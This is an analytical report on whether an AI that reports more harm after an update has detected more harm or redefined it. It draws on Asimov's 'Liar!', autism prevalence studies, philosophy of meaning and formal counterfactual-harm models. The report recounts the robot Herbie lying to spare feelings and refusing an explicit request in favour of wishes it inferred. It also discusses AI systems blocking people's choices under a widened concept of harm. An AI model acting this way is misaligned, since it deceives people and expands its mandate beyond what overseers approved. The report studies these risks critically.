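# Better detection of harm versus redefinition of harm in AI models of human welfare

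## Why an AI may report more harm as it understands people better

An AI system that judges whether people have been harmed relies on a model of human lives and minds. When better data or training improves that model, the system may report more harm than before. It may be detecting harm that the cruder model missed, or the improved model may have changed what the system counts as harm, so that it now judges the same facts differently. These two cases look alike from the outside, but they call for different responses from whoever supervises the system.

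Isaac Asimov wrote about this problem in his short story "Liar!", published in the May 1941 issue of Astounding. It concerns Herbie, a robot that comes off the assembly line able to read minds. Every robot brain in the story carries one fundamental rule: "On no conditions is a human being to be injured in any way." Herbie tells Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, that a colleague loves her. He tells the mathematician Peter Bogert that the director, Alfred Lanning, has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. Both statements are false, but they are what Calvin and Bogert want to hear. When the colleague announces his engagement to someone else, Calvin works out what has happened. She asks the two men whether the rule against injury also covers hurt feelings, a deflated ego or blasted hopes. Lanning starts to ask what a robot would know about such things, then remembers that Herbie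 can read minds.

Herbie may have seen more than other robots, or he may have followed a different rule. The rule's wording suggests that he saw more, because "in any way" covers feelings if feelings can be injured, and Bogert himself tells Calvin that the rule means any kind of injury. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats the stories as thought experiments in system design and also reads this one as showing that a robot that becomes aware of human feelings has to weigh psychological harm alongside physical harm. The engineers' surprise suggests instead that Herbie followed a different rule. Neither man had thought of a disappointed hope as an injury until Calvin raised the idea, and a rule that its makers would have applied only to physical injuries has changed in use once a robot applies it to disappointed hopes.

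The story leaves out the comparison that would settle the question. Suppose Calvin had explicitly told an ordinary robot that she loved her colleague and that the truth would hurt her. If that robot had also lied, the rule already covered feelings and Herbie was only better at detecting them. If it had told her the truth, Herbie was following a different rule.

### Definitions

A few fixed terms help to keep the two explanations apart, and a school nurse can illustrate all of them.

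A *welfare model* is an AI's internal account of how people are faring and what would make them better or worse off. The nurse has an informal equivalent. She knows that a boy who asks to lie down before every swimming lesson may be frightened rather than ill. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) sketches a formal version, in which an agent models another person's well-being and has a single preference, to keep that person from harm. The preference is a probability distribution over the person's level of harm, with more probability on low levels than on high ones. For several people, the single harm value becomes a list with one value per person. The distribution specifies which levels of harm the agent prefers, but not which situations count as a high level of harm. A system that learns its model of people from data may determine this as it learns.

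The *criterion* is the rule, written or learned, for classifying someone as "harmed" or "not harmed" from a description of their situation. The nurse's criterion for fever is a temperature of 38 degrees or more. The *extension* of a concept is the set of cases it applies to. For the nurse's concept of fever, the extension is every pupil in the building at 38 degrees or above, whether or not anyone has measured them.

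*Better detection* finds more cases under the same criterion. If a school nurse replaces a thermometer that reads half a degree low, she finds more children with fevers, but those children already had fevers by her existing standard. *Redefinition* changes the criterion. If she lowers the threshold for sending children home to 37.5 degrees, a girl at 37.6 who would have stayed at school is now sent home. The nurse may announce the new threshold, or she may grow more cautious after a bad winter and lower it without noticing. Psychologists call this kind of gradual widening *concept creep* when it happens to ideas such as abuse and trauma.

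A learned system's knowledge of people and its standard for harm may be stored in the same parameters, and one round of training can change both. An overseer, the person or body responsible for checking the system, also cannot assume that the system's standard was ever the human one. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) argues, in discussing Asimov's rule, that nobody can give an AI a ban on harm unless the AI has the concept of harm or a suitably related one.

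Human judges also both get better at detecting harm and change what they count as harm. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) cites psychological research in which people's knowledge of history affects their ability to perceive racism, which looks like better detection. It also cites work in which circumstances or temperament prime people to take ambiguous statements as harmful, which looks more like a change in what they count as harm. The paper's own example could be either. A user enjoys food recommendations that draw on her culture, later learns how such recommendations can stereotype people, and comes to find them reductive. She may have noticed a slight that was always there, or she may have adopted a new standard that makes a harmless suggestion count as a slight. An overseer who checks an AI against users' complaints is therefore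 relying on a standard that can also change.

### Three sources of a rising count

A count of harm can also rise because the world got worse. If one sets false alarms aside, the number of reports follows from a simple product:

reports = people observed × share who meet the criterion × share of those whom the system finds

Suppose a service monitors 10,000 people. In its first year, 400 of them meet its criterion for harm and it detects half, so it reports 200 cases. The next year it reports 400. Life may have become harder, so that 800 people now meet the same criterion and the service still detects half. The service may have improved, so that it detects all of the original 400. Or it may have loosened its criterion, so that 800 people meet it and the service still detects half. A combination of these changes could also produce the same total, and published figures on distress in chatbot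 conversations have the same ambiguity.

Autism diagnoses show how hard it is to separate better detection from redefinition, even with decades of records. *Autism spectrum disorder* (2026) compares the earliest population study, which estimated 4 cases per 10,000 children in the English county of Middlesex, with a recent estimate of 1 in 57 among schoolchildren in the United Kingdom, a 44-fold increase. The core written criteria persisted, but clinicians came to interpret and apply them more loosely, which, according to the paper, lowered the threshold for diagnosis. If so, someone who compared only the written criteria would have missed much of the change.

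Researchers have tried to separate the causes of such increases. *A comparison of temporal trends in United States autism prevalence* (2014) re-examines one attempt, a study of a seven- to eightfold rise in autism in Californian records for children born between 1990 and 2003. That study attributed a factor of 2.2 to changed diagnostic criteria, 1.56 to the inclusion of milder cases and 1.24 to earlier diagnosis. Together these multiply to about 4.2, which leaves a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 for a real increase or unmeasured causes.

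The estimate is uncertain, though. The figure for milder cases was a worst case and may be close to 1, which would raise the unexplained remainder to between 2.6 and 2.9. The figure for changed criteria came from a Finnish comparison of the 1994 edition of the American diagnostic manual with the original definition of autism, but the manual's previous edition was arguably the more relevant starting point for those years. The size of the redefinition therefore depends on which earlier criterion is used.

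Other studies attribute different shares of the rise in autism diagnoses to changed practice. King and Bearman, whose work *Autism prevalence and the limits of diagnostic expansion* (2026) reviews, examined the records of 7,003 Californian clients and attributed 26.4% of the caseload growth between 1992 and 2005 to diagnostic change alone. For Denmark, *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder* (2026) cites an analysis of national registries that attributes about 60% of the increase to changes in reporting practices. *From Genetic Determinism to Epigenetic Regulation* (2026) gives more weight to a genuine rise, based on data from several countries. These estimates cover different places and periods and define changed practice differently, so they do not directly contradict each other. They do show that separating changed practice from a genuine rise requires evidence beyond the total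 number of diagnoses.

Checking that the new cases are correct does not by itself show why there are more of them. *Rate of first recorded diagnosis of autism and other pervasive developmental disorders* (2004) found striking increases in these diagnoses in British general practice between 1988 and 2001. A review of clinical records indicated that over 90% of the diagnoses were likely to be right. But the researchers could not assess how often doctors had failed to diagnose a child, and they concluded that the extent of any true increase was uncertain. Similarly, an overseer who samples an AI's new reports and agrees with nearly all of them has reason to trust the reports but little evidence about why their number rose.

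A steady number of harm reports is also weak evidence that an AI's criterion for harm has stayed the same, because a looser criterion can hide a real fall in harm. *More Treatment, but Not Less Anxiety and Mood Disorders* (2023) examines why these disorders have not become rarer although more people receive treatment. One hypothesis is that treatment did reduce them, but looser diagnosis pushed the numbers back up. According to the paper, this is unlikely in surveys where trained interviewers use structured questions, but more plausible in ordinary medical settings.

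### What each mistake costs

Whoever sets an AI to look out for harm gives it a mandate, however loosely worded. If the system gets better at detecting harm, the people it newly identifies were already covered by that mandate, and the overseer owes them whatever help it provides for. If the system instead redefines harm, it expands the mandate without approval from anyone with the authority to change it, though its new judgments may be wise.

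English judges had to make this choice in *Regina v. Burstow; Regina v. Ireland* (1997), when the House of Lords considered whether mental illness could count as "bodily harm" under an Act of 1861. Lord Steyn granted that psychiatry was in its infancy when Parliament passed the Act, but held that courts must read it in light of the best current science on the link between the body and psychiatric injury. He concluded that the Act covers recognizable psychiatric illness.

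That can be called better detection, since the judges kept the law's wording and learned more about bodies, though a defendant could fairly call it redefinition. The judges decided in public and gave reasons, and Parliament could still overrule them. They also set a limit. The earlier judgment in *Regina v Burstow* (1996) cites the ruling in *R v Chan-Fook*, which included psychiatric injury but excluded mere fear, distress or panic. Herbie's rule came to cover hurt feelings without any such decision, and the engineers found out only after he had misled two of them.

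The opposite mistake, letting a narrow definition exclude a real injury, is just as serious, and the same case shows how it could happen. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 5 Interactive key cases* describes how Burstow wanted a relationship with a woman who did not want one with him. He sent her more than 800 letters, telephoned repeatedly, watched her house from his car and wrote on her door. A consultant psychiatrist found that she had a severe depressive illness. Burstow's appeal rested partly on the claim that such an illness is not bodily harm. Had the judges agreed, that law would not have covered her evident injury.

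An overseer makes Burstow's argument whenever he sees reports of harm rise after an update and concludes, without checking, that the model has become oversensitive. He is most tempted to do this when the model has started to detect quiet forms of distress that earlier systems and busy people missed. *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder* questions looser diagnosis, but it also attributes part of the rise in diagnoses to better case-finding in women, adults and minorities whom services had neglected. Dismissing the whole increase as inflation would mean neglecting these groups again.

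Either error can also affect the next round of training. If developers mistake better detection for a change of definition, they may train the model to stop reporting the harm it has newly found, and the people affected will be overlooked. If they mistake a change of definition for better detection, they will judge the next version against the looser criterion, so another shift of the same size will look small. Caution is therefore not a general reason to prefer either explanation.

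### When the AI acts on its verdicts

People remain free to disagree with a system that only reports harm, so its definition of harm matters more when it can also restrict what they do. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, in *Laws of Robotics* (2021), Asimov's "Liar!" contains only the ban on injury, and he first stated all three laws a year later. The full set ranks preventing harm above obeying human orders. Clarke infers that a robot could not serve as a tool in self-mutilation or suicide, so the ban already covers choices that mainly affect the chooser. Under such a ranking, each new kind of case that counts as harm reduces what people can tell the robot to do. A robot that counts disappointment as harm has grounds to interfere with a job application or a marriage proposal, whereas one that counts only physical injury will block few decisions.

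Herbie does something close to this. Lanning tells him that he and Bogert want to hear what went wrong in the assembly. Herbie refuses because he also detects a wish not to lose face to a machine. He may be right, but he is acting on what he infers Lanning wants instead of what Lanning said he wanted, and Lanning cannot check the inference.

Coyne (2015), in *the hermeneutical intractability of asimovs three laws of robotics*, asks how far ahead a robot would have to see, and how much it would have to know, to be sure that someone was on a harmful path before intervening. A better welfare model weakens this objection because it can predict more, but it doesn't settle whether the predicted outcome should count as harm. Intervention also removes evidence that would help answer that question. If an AI only warns a woman against a risky job and she takes it anyway, she and the overseer can later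 compare the warning with how she fared. They can't make that comparison if the AI keeps her from taking the job.

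## Whether the concept of harm stays the same when knowledge grows

Whether a new verdict is better detection or redefinition depends partly on what keeps a concept the same while beliefs about it change. Philosophers have rival accounts of this, which can be compared using one hypothetical case. A company uses an AI to monitor its staff for harm. A clerk joins the accounts office, where his colleagues are polite but leave him off the messages about lunch and let conversations lapse when he sits down. Nobody insults him, and he does not complain. Last year's version of the AI classified people in his position as "not harmed", but this year's version, trained on far more evidence about how people live and feel, classifies them as "harmed".

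### Words for things whose nature is still unknown

The best-known argument for calling the new verdict a discovery comes from work on words such as "water" and "gold". In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagines a planet called Twin Earth that is just like Earth except that its lakes contain a compound he calls XYZ, which looks and tastes the same as H2O. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart, and a speaker on Earth could have had a counterpart on Twin Earth with exactly the same thoughts. Putnam still holds that the Earth speaker's word "water" already applied only to H2O.

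His explanation starts from samples. When someone points at a glass and says "this is water", he means by "water" whatever is the same liquid as most of what people around him call water. Scientists may need a long time to find out which liquids are the same. An Earth speaker who called XYZ water in 1750 would have been mistaken about that, and one who refused to in 1850 would have corrected the mistake without changing the word's meaning.

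Saul Kripke independently reached a similar view in the lectures of January 1970 that became *Naming and Necessity*. People first pick out gold by marks such as its yellow colour, but the word stands for the substance. Iron pyrites has the same marks but isn't gold, and some gold could turn out to be white. Kripke also mentions polywater, a supposed form of water that Soviet scientists had recently reported and whose odd behaviour chemists later put down to impurities. He says that if it really was the same substance as water, it was water, however different it looked. In his view, such discoveries do not change a word's meaning, because the possibility of making them "was part of the original enterprise".

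The clerk's case resembles polywater. Exclusion lacks the usual marks of harm, such as bruises, tears and complaints. But suppose the new AI has found that exclusion affects people as open cruelty does, making them sleep badly, dread work and withdraw from friends. On this account, the word "harm" always applied to what happened to the clerk, and the AI has only now detected it.

Putnam also describes a thought experiment that suggests how to check such a claim. He imagines a piece of metal that Archimedes would have taken for gold but a modern chemist would not. If Archimedes saw it separate into two metals when melted, he could tell without modern theory that it behaved unlike his other gold, and he would start to doubt that it was gold. An overseer could likewise show the evidence about excluded workers to the people who wrote the AI's instructions. If they say they would have wanted such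 cases reported had they known, that is evidence of discovery rather than redefinition.

The people who wrote the instructions might not agree that "harm" covered exclusion all along. They might reply that they always knew exclusion made people miserable and never meant to include it. Putnam considers a critic who expects Archimedes to answer in a similar way, saying that the metal has all the properties it takes to be gold and that its odd behaviour doesn't matter. Putnam is confident that modern speakers don't use "gold" that way, but it is less clear that nobody uses "harm" that way.

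Even if the two versions of the AI identify the same cases as people do, they may not share the human concept. Kripke observes that a blind man can use "light" to refer to the same phenomenon as sighted people, yet seem to lack so much that others may say he has a different concept. An AI that infers loneliness from message logs is in a similar position.

### Whether harm has a hidden nature

The argument from gold works only if the standard cases of harm share an underlying nature, as samples of gold do, and they may not. A broken leg, the death of a child and a fraud that the victim never discovers have little in common physically. Kripke allows that a sample can turn out to be mixed, and he thinks that people's reactions would then vary. They might say that there are two kinds of gold, or they might stop using the word. *Externalism without Essentialism* questions the appeal to underlying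 natures even in chemistry. It argues that Kripke's commitment to essences does not fit how scientists classify things, and that without this commitment Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth loses its support.

Unlike "water", "harm" also guides conduct, since saying that someone is being harmed normally gives a reason to stop it. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons based their Moral Twin Earth argument on this kind of difference. They directed it against the philosopher Richard Boyd, who had extended Kripke and Putnam's approach to moral words. On Boyd's view, "good" refers to whatever natural property causally regulates people's use of the word, much as H2O regulates the use of "water".

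Horgan and Timmons imagine another planet whose people use "good" and "right" just as people on Earth do, to praise, to blame and to decide what to do. Only the property that regulates the words differs. On Earth it concerns the consequences of actions, and on the other planet it concerns duties that hold whatever the consequences. If moral words worked like "water", the two populations would mean different things and would only seem to disagree. Horgan and Timmons expect readers to judge that the disagreement is real. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think this objection makes any theory it applies to hopeless, if the theory treats moral facts as natural facts independent of anyone's opinion.

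The same story can be told about two AI systems. Suffering regulates one system's use of "harm", frustrated wishes regulate the other's, and the two give different verdicts on the clerk. It would be strange to tell his manager that both are right, each in its own language, because the manager wants to know whether to act. So if the argument succeeds, two versions of an AI can apply different criteria and still give rival answers to one question. Finding out what drives the AI's verdicts also does not tell the overseer whether they are correct. Sinhababu (2018), in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, points out that someone who knows that H2O regulates the concept of water can conclude that water is H2O, but that knowing what regulates a moral concept does not reveal the moral truth.

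Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk the intuitions behind the Moral Twin Earth argument, and Horgan and Timmons defended them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Elliott and Isserow criticise the argument in *Moral Kombat*, arguing that disagreement between communities raises no special difficulty for analytic naturalism, the view that moral claims can be analysed in natural terms.

The reply most relevant to harm is Gert's *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* (2006). It concerns response-dependent accounts, which explain a property through people's reactions, as one might explain redness through how things look to normal viewers. Sean Holland had used a version of the Moral Twin Earth argument against response-dependent accounts of moral value, but Gert argues that it fails against such accounts of more basic notions, including harm and benefit.

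If harm does depend on responses, it makes a difference whose responses count. Putnam faces a similar choice with water, between a standard that varies from one possible world to another and a standard that the actual world sets for all of them. He chooses the second. With times in place of worlds, the two options for harm are roughly:

(1) At any time *t*, a situation is harmful if and only if people at *t* would respond to it with aversion.

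(2) At any time *t*, a situation is harmful if and only if people at the starting time *t*₀ would respond to it with aversion.

A company that retrains its AI every year on fresh ratings from its staff is following (1). Over time, the clerk may come to count as harmed only because the raters have grown more sensitive. The same facts then get a different verdict, so harm has been redefined even though the wording of the definition hasn't changed. Under (2), the company would keep using the original ratings, so a change in the raters would make no difference.

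### Cases that old usage does not settle

Putnam's account of water assumes that existing usage of the word, together with the facts, decides new cases. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann doubted in 1945 that usage always does this. Suppose a creature that everyone calls a cat grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Someone could call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, and ordinary usage doesn't favour either description because nobody had prepared for the case. Waismann used the term *open texture* for the way a word can be clear in every case so far and still leave the next one undecided. Margalit explains in *Open Texture* that people cannot foresee all the situations in which they might have to apply an empirical term, so no set of rules can settle its use in all of them.

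Open texture is not a very convincing explanation of the clerk's case as described, because people have long snubbed one another and English speakers have had plenty of occasions to decide whether a snub harms anyone. But suppose office calendar software learns from past habits whom to invite to lunch and drops the clerk from the list. No colleague chose to exclude him, and he never finds out. Open texture is a more plausible explanation in this case, since the way people have used the word "harm" may not settle whether he is harmed. If it doesn't, neither version of the AI has misread the concept.

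An overseer could claim open texture too quickly, though. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* argues that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. If the overseer can't tell whether the clerk is harmed, he may know too little about the clerk. The meaning of "harm" leaves the case open only if the overseer still couldn't tell after learning everything about the clerk's feelings, wishes and prospects.

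### Changing a concept on purpose

People also revise concepts deliberately, and philosophers call the practice of assessing and improving them *conceptual engineering*. Sally Haslanger, for example, has asked which concepts of race and gender would best help people understand and fight injustice, even if the answers depart from common usage. Developers do something similar when they expand an AI's definition of harm to include subtle exclusion because they think the old definition protected too few people.

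P. F. Strawson raised the standard objection in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who proposed replacing loose everyday concepts with exact scientific ones. Strawson replied that this changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) explain that the worry extends to any proposal to give an existing word a new meaning or extension. In the company's case, the manager asked whether his staff were being harmed, and the revised AI answers a question about something else that it also calls harm. According to *The Old Problem Problem*, the objection still lacks a fully satisfactory treatment after more than sixty years.

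Herman Cappelen replies in *Fixing Language* that a topic can stay the same when a word's extension changes. Suppose a manager said in 1990 that her firm did not tolerate bullying, and her successor repeats the sentence today. Most people would report that the two said the same thing, although the successor's word covers online messages that did not exist in 1990. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, accepts that this answers the version of the objection based on such everyday judgments, but finds that it fails against another version with a different motivation. Sawyer, in *The role of concepts in fixing language*, argues that Cappelen cannot explain why the topic stays the same, because his framework does not refer to concepts.

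An overseer needs more than sameness of topic. Last year's AI and this year's can both report on harm to staff while one counts twice as many cases as the other from the same records. A shared topic is enough for the two managers to discuss bullying, but nobody can plot the two AIs' totals on one graph and read off a trend.

Belleri (2021) suggests a way of limiting the objection. She finds both the appeal to topics and the idea that a concept stays the same if it keeps its function inadequate. She proposes instead that people can begin an inquiry as either semantically conservative, which rules out changes of meaning, or semantically progressive, which permits them. The company's annual count of harm should be conservative, because its purpose is comparison. A study of what makes office life bad for people can be progressive, and a new concept of harm may be a useful result.

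### A harm that had no name

Strawson's objection is hardest to believe where people suffered something before anyone had a word for it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker's central example is Carmita Wood, who worked in nuclear physics at Cornell University. A professor persistently made unwanted sexual advances to her, and she left her job. When she had to explain to an official why she had left, she had no concept that would have helped him understand her experience. Women who knew her story decided to hold a public meeting about such behaviour. They needed a name for it to advertise the meeting, and someone suggested "sexual harassment".

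Fricker finds two injustices here. One is the professor's conduct. The other, which she calls *hermeneutical injustice*, is that a gap in shared concepts put Wood at an unfair disadvantage in understanding what had happened to her. The professor's conduct wronged Wood whether or not anybody had a name for it. It would be absurd to say that she was harmed only when the women agreed on a name, because they chose it to describe something that had already happened to her.

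Wood's case is the strongest support for the view that a new concept can reveal an old harm. Only the concept of sexual harassment was new. People who already thought it harmful to drive someone from her job by unwanted advances could recognize the harm in Wood's case once they had a good description of it. The new term let them draw a finer distinction without changing their criterion for harm, and a formal model can represent that kind of refinement.

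A new label for a harm can also change how people understand it. In *New Words for Old Wrongs*, Maitra (2018) uses "sexual harassment" and "statutory rape" as case studies. She argues that such labels let people see an experience as a new instance of a wrong they already know, but also distort their understanding of it. An AI that labels the clerk's lunches "bullying" might bring his situation to the manager's attention but also suggest that someone bullied him, when each of his colleagues may only have been shy.

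The clerk's silence is therefore weak evidence that he is unharmed, since he may lack the words, as Wood did. But Wood did not want the advances and gave up her job over them, which supports the judgment that she was harmed. The clerk has so far done nothing similar. If he has been making excuses to stay at home, and the description of subtle exclusion helps him understand why, his case is more like hers.

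### How the verdict depends on what is good for people

Harming someone means, roughly, making them worse off, so the verdict on the clerk also depends on what makes a life go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes well-being as what is ultimately good for a person, rather than merely useful to them, and divides theories of it into three groups. Hedonists identify well-being with the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists identify it with getting what one wants, and in the standard versions a desire can go unfulfilled without the person feeling or knowing it. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

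Suppose three clerks are left out of lunch in the same way. The first wants company and is miserable. The second wants his colleagues to like him, wrongly believes they do, and is as cheerful as he would be if they did. The third prefers to eat alone and is content, though he has no friends at work.

| Clerk | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list with friendship on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miserable | harmed | harmed | harmed |
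| Deceived | not harmed | harmed | harmed |
| Solitary | not harmed | not harmed | harmed |

An AI that already judges harm by people's desires gets better at detecting harm when it learns from better evidence what the deceived clerk wants. An AI that replaces hedonism with the objective list has changed its criterion, because it now counts three cases of harm instead of one without having learned anything new about the clerks.

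The theories also differ in how much hidden harm there is to discover. Kripke points out that heat could exist even if nobody felt it, but that a pain could not exist without being a pain. On a hedonist theory, then, an AI can find misery that a person's colleagues overlooked, but it cannot find misery that makes no difference to how anyone feels. Desire theories and objective lists allow for harms that even the victim does not suspect.

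A defender of the AI could say that the move to the objective list was a discovery. Hedonists and their critics both use "well-being" to mean whatever is ultimately good for a person, but they disagree about what that is. If friendship is such a good, the hedonist AI had a false theory of harm and the move corrected it, as chemists corrected false beliefs about water. The defender may be right, but chemists could show Archimedes an experiment, and no comparable experiment would persuade a hedonist, who can accept every fact about the solitary clerk and still deny that he is worse off. An overseer therefore has good reason to record such a shift as a change of criterion, even if he believes the new theory.

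### Discovery, change, or a decision

How to classify the clerk's case depends on facts the story has so far left open. If the company had told the AI to report anything that makes staff miserable, and the update revealed that excluded clerks are miserable, the new verdict is a discovery. If last year's version already represented their misery but did not count it as harm, and this year's version does, the criterion has changed, though the change may still be an improvement.

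The AI's instructions and the ordinary use of "harm" may also fail to settle the matter. Often this is because a harm is a loss relative to some *baseline*, the situation with which a person's own is compared. The clerk is worse off than he would be in a friendly office and better off than when he was unemployed. Norcross, in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, defends a contextualist account, on which the linguistic context helps determine what a claim about harm means. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong prefers to say that such claims always involve a contrast with some alternative, and Norcross thinks their positions are quite close. If neither the instructions nor the context supplies a baseline for the clerk, there is not yet an answer to whether he is harmed, and more data about him will not provide one.

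Someone has to decide what baseline to judge harm against, just as the House of Lords had to decide whether "bodily harm" covered psychiatric illness. If the company training the AI doesn't choose a baseline, the AI will still apply one whenever it judges whether something is harmful, and the next round of training may replace that baseline with another that no one chose either.

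## A formal model of finer distinctions and fixed values

Formal definitions of harm treat the baseline as an explicit input, alongside facts and values. The usual starting point is the *counterfactual comparative account*, according to which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) expresses this account as a formula that an AI could use to calculate the harm its actions cause. The formula helps to separate better detection from redefinition because one can change each input while holding the others fixed.

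### The formula for counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%. Either way 80% survive, but doctors prefer Treatment 1. Everyone who dies after Treatment 1 would have died anyway, whereas half of the people Treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it.

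The formula captures this difference by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a *default action*, which in this case is giving no treatment:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here *a* is the action taken, *x* the context and *y* the outcome. The default action is *ā*, and *y′* is an outcome it might have produced. *P* is the probability that *ā* would have produced *y′*, given what actually happened, and *U* measures how good an outcome is for the person. The sum runs over all possible outcomes *y′*. The "max" makes the sum count only the outcomes in which the person would have been better off, so a chance that the action helped her does not cancel a chance that it hurt her.

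Suppose survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. If a patient dies after Treatment 2, she had a 50% chance of surviving untreated, so the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die after Treatment 2, its expected harm is 0.1 per patient, compared with zero for Treatment 1.

### Which input has changed

The formula needs a causal model, which describes what each action leads to and what would have happened otherwise. It also needs a utility function and a default action, which supplies the baseline.

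Suppose a hospital's AI at first assumes that a new drug works like Treatment 1. It then acquires a better causal model, which shows that the drug works like Treatment 2. Its estimate of harm rises from 0 to 100 per 1,000 patients. This is better detection, because the AI values survival as it did before and still compares the drug with no treatment. An overseer who looked only at survival rates would see no reason for the higher estimate, since 80% of patients survive under both models.

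Changing the utility function redefines harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) mention a parent who refuses a child ice cream, a case one might judge by either the child's utility function or the parent's. An AI that switches from one to the other can reverse its verdict on whether the refusal harmed the child without learning anything new about the child or the ice cream. The move from hedonism to an objective list in the case of the three clerks also changed the utility function.

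A new baseline can have the same effect. Beckers and colleagues use a *default utility*, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. In one of their examples, a customer considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default is plausibly that the waiter gets one, so the customer harms him. In a country where nobody expects a tip, the customer merely fails to benefit him. The causal structure and the utilities are the same in both places. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing a default, and they consider it an advantage that their definition lets people state exactly where they disagree.

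In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same authors measure the amount of harm as:

harm = max(0, min(default utility, utility of the alternative) − actual utility)

They describe a patient whose medicine keeps him stable at a utility of 0.5. Surgery would probably restore him to 1 but might kill him. If he regards anything short of normal health as unacceptable, the default is 1 and the medicine harms him by 0.5. Once he is used to the medicine, 0.5 seems a reasonable default and the harm falls to zero, although he is no healthier.

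Whether this fall is redefinition depends on how the AI set the default before. If it always set the default at whatever the patient was used to, it has applied the same rule to a new fact about him. If it previously used normal health as the default for everyone and now uses what each patient is used to, its criterion has changed. To tell these cases apart, an overseer needs to know the rule that sets the default as well as its current value.

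The causal model can also contain choices that are not purely factual. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer's model gives the car only two options, to hit the fence or do nothing, and doing nothing would have injured Bob more severely. Bob adds a third option, alerting him, and claims that he would have escaped unhurt. Engineers might add this option because they discover that Bob could have reacted in time, which is a new fact. If they already knew that and only now decide that the car should have considered alerting him, they have changed what they compare the crash with.

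Richens and colleagues also allow a choice of which causal paths to include. In one of their cases, Alice steals one dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve, a better thief, from stealing two. In another, Alice shoots Bob dead so that Eve cannot torture him to death. The two cases have the same causal structure, but people tend to think that Alice harms Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues explain this by counting only the direct effect of Alice's action in the robbery and its total effect in the shooting. An AI that switched from total to direct effects would therefore report new harms even if its facts, utilities and default action stayed the same.

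These choices can change the figures substantially. For the two treatments, *Quantifying Harm* takes being cured as the default and compares each treatment with every alternative. By this definition, Treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die but would have survived with Treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms 20%. Richens and colleagues get 0% and 10% respectively. An AI that switched from their definition to the one in *Quantifying Harm* would start reporting 160 harmed patients per 1,000 for Treatment 1, even though its medical knowledge had not changed.

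### Splitting a category

In practice an AI cannot assign a separate utility to every detail of every life, so it has to put people into categories such as "lives alone" and estimate how well people in each category are doing. A better welfare model can split these categories into finer ones.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives a formal account of such splits. In its example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange. At first each sees only two options, dividing the orange or fighting over it. They then realize they can divide it in several ways. The arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so giving the seeds to one and the rind to the other suits both better than an ordinary division. In the model, a *refinement* replaces one option with two or more narrower options that together cover it. London and Mohseni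 apply this to an agent's own options, but one can split descriptions of other people's situations in the same way.

For harm, the simplest way to hold values fixed during a split is to require that the old category's value equals the average of its parts, weighted by how probable each part is. This can be called the *averaging condition*:

v = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Suppose an AI gives living alone a value of 11. It then learns to distinguish people who enjoy living alone, whose lives it values at 15, from people who are lonely, whose lives it values at 7. If the two groups are equally large, the average is still 11, so the AI can now tell who is lonely without having changed its overall assessment of how people who live alone are doing.

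London and Mohseni use a similar but weaker assumption, which they call the *refinement reflection principle*. Under this principle, an agent's current value for an option equals the value the agent expects to give it after refining it. The agent therefore does not expect refinement to raise or lower the average, but a particular refinement still can. For example, an agent that values a category at 11 might think it equally likely that the parts will turn out to be worth 7 and 9 or 13 and 15. The average will then be either 8 or 14. The expected average is 11, so the agent satisfies the principle, but either split will violate the averaging condition.

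### Why finer categories can only add harm

The following result is original to this report. If harm is max(0, *b* − *v*), where *b* is the baseline and *v* is how well a person is doing, then a split that satisfies the averaging condition can never lower the total harm the AI measures.

Before the split, average harm in the category is max(0, *b* − *v*). Afterwards it is:

p₁ max(0, b − v₁) + p₂ max(0, b − v₂) + …

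Each "max" term is at least *b* minus the value of that part. The weighted sum is therefore at least *b* − *v*, because *v* is the average value of the parts. No term is negative, so the sum is also at least 0. Average harm after the split is thus at least max(0, *b* − *v*), the harm before the split.

The harm function is *convex*, which means that its average over several values is never less than its value at their average. Here, harm stays the same if all the parts fall on the same side of the baseline and rises if some fall above it and others below.

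Suppose the baseline for people who live alone is 10 and the AI gives them an average value of 11, so it measures no harm. When the AI splits the group, the lonely half are 3 below the baseline and the other half are above it, so average harm rises to 1.5. The baseline is still 10 and the average value for the whole group is still 11, so a rise in measured harm does not by itself show that the AI has redefined harm.

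The extra harm comes with an equal amount of extra benefit. Benefit is max(0, *v* − *b*), the amount by which someone is above the baseline. Average benefit was 1 before the split. It is 2.5 afterwards, because half the people are now 5 above the baseline. Harm and benefit have both risen by 1.5, so the difference between them is still 1. This follows from a theorem by Richens and colleagues, who proved that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus that of the default action. If the averages stay the same, this difference does too. An AI that reports only harm will therefore make its discoveries look entirely bad by leaving out the equal rise in benefit.

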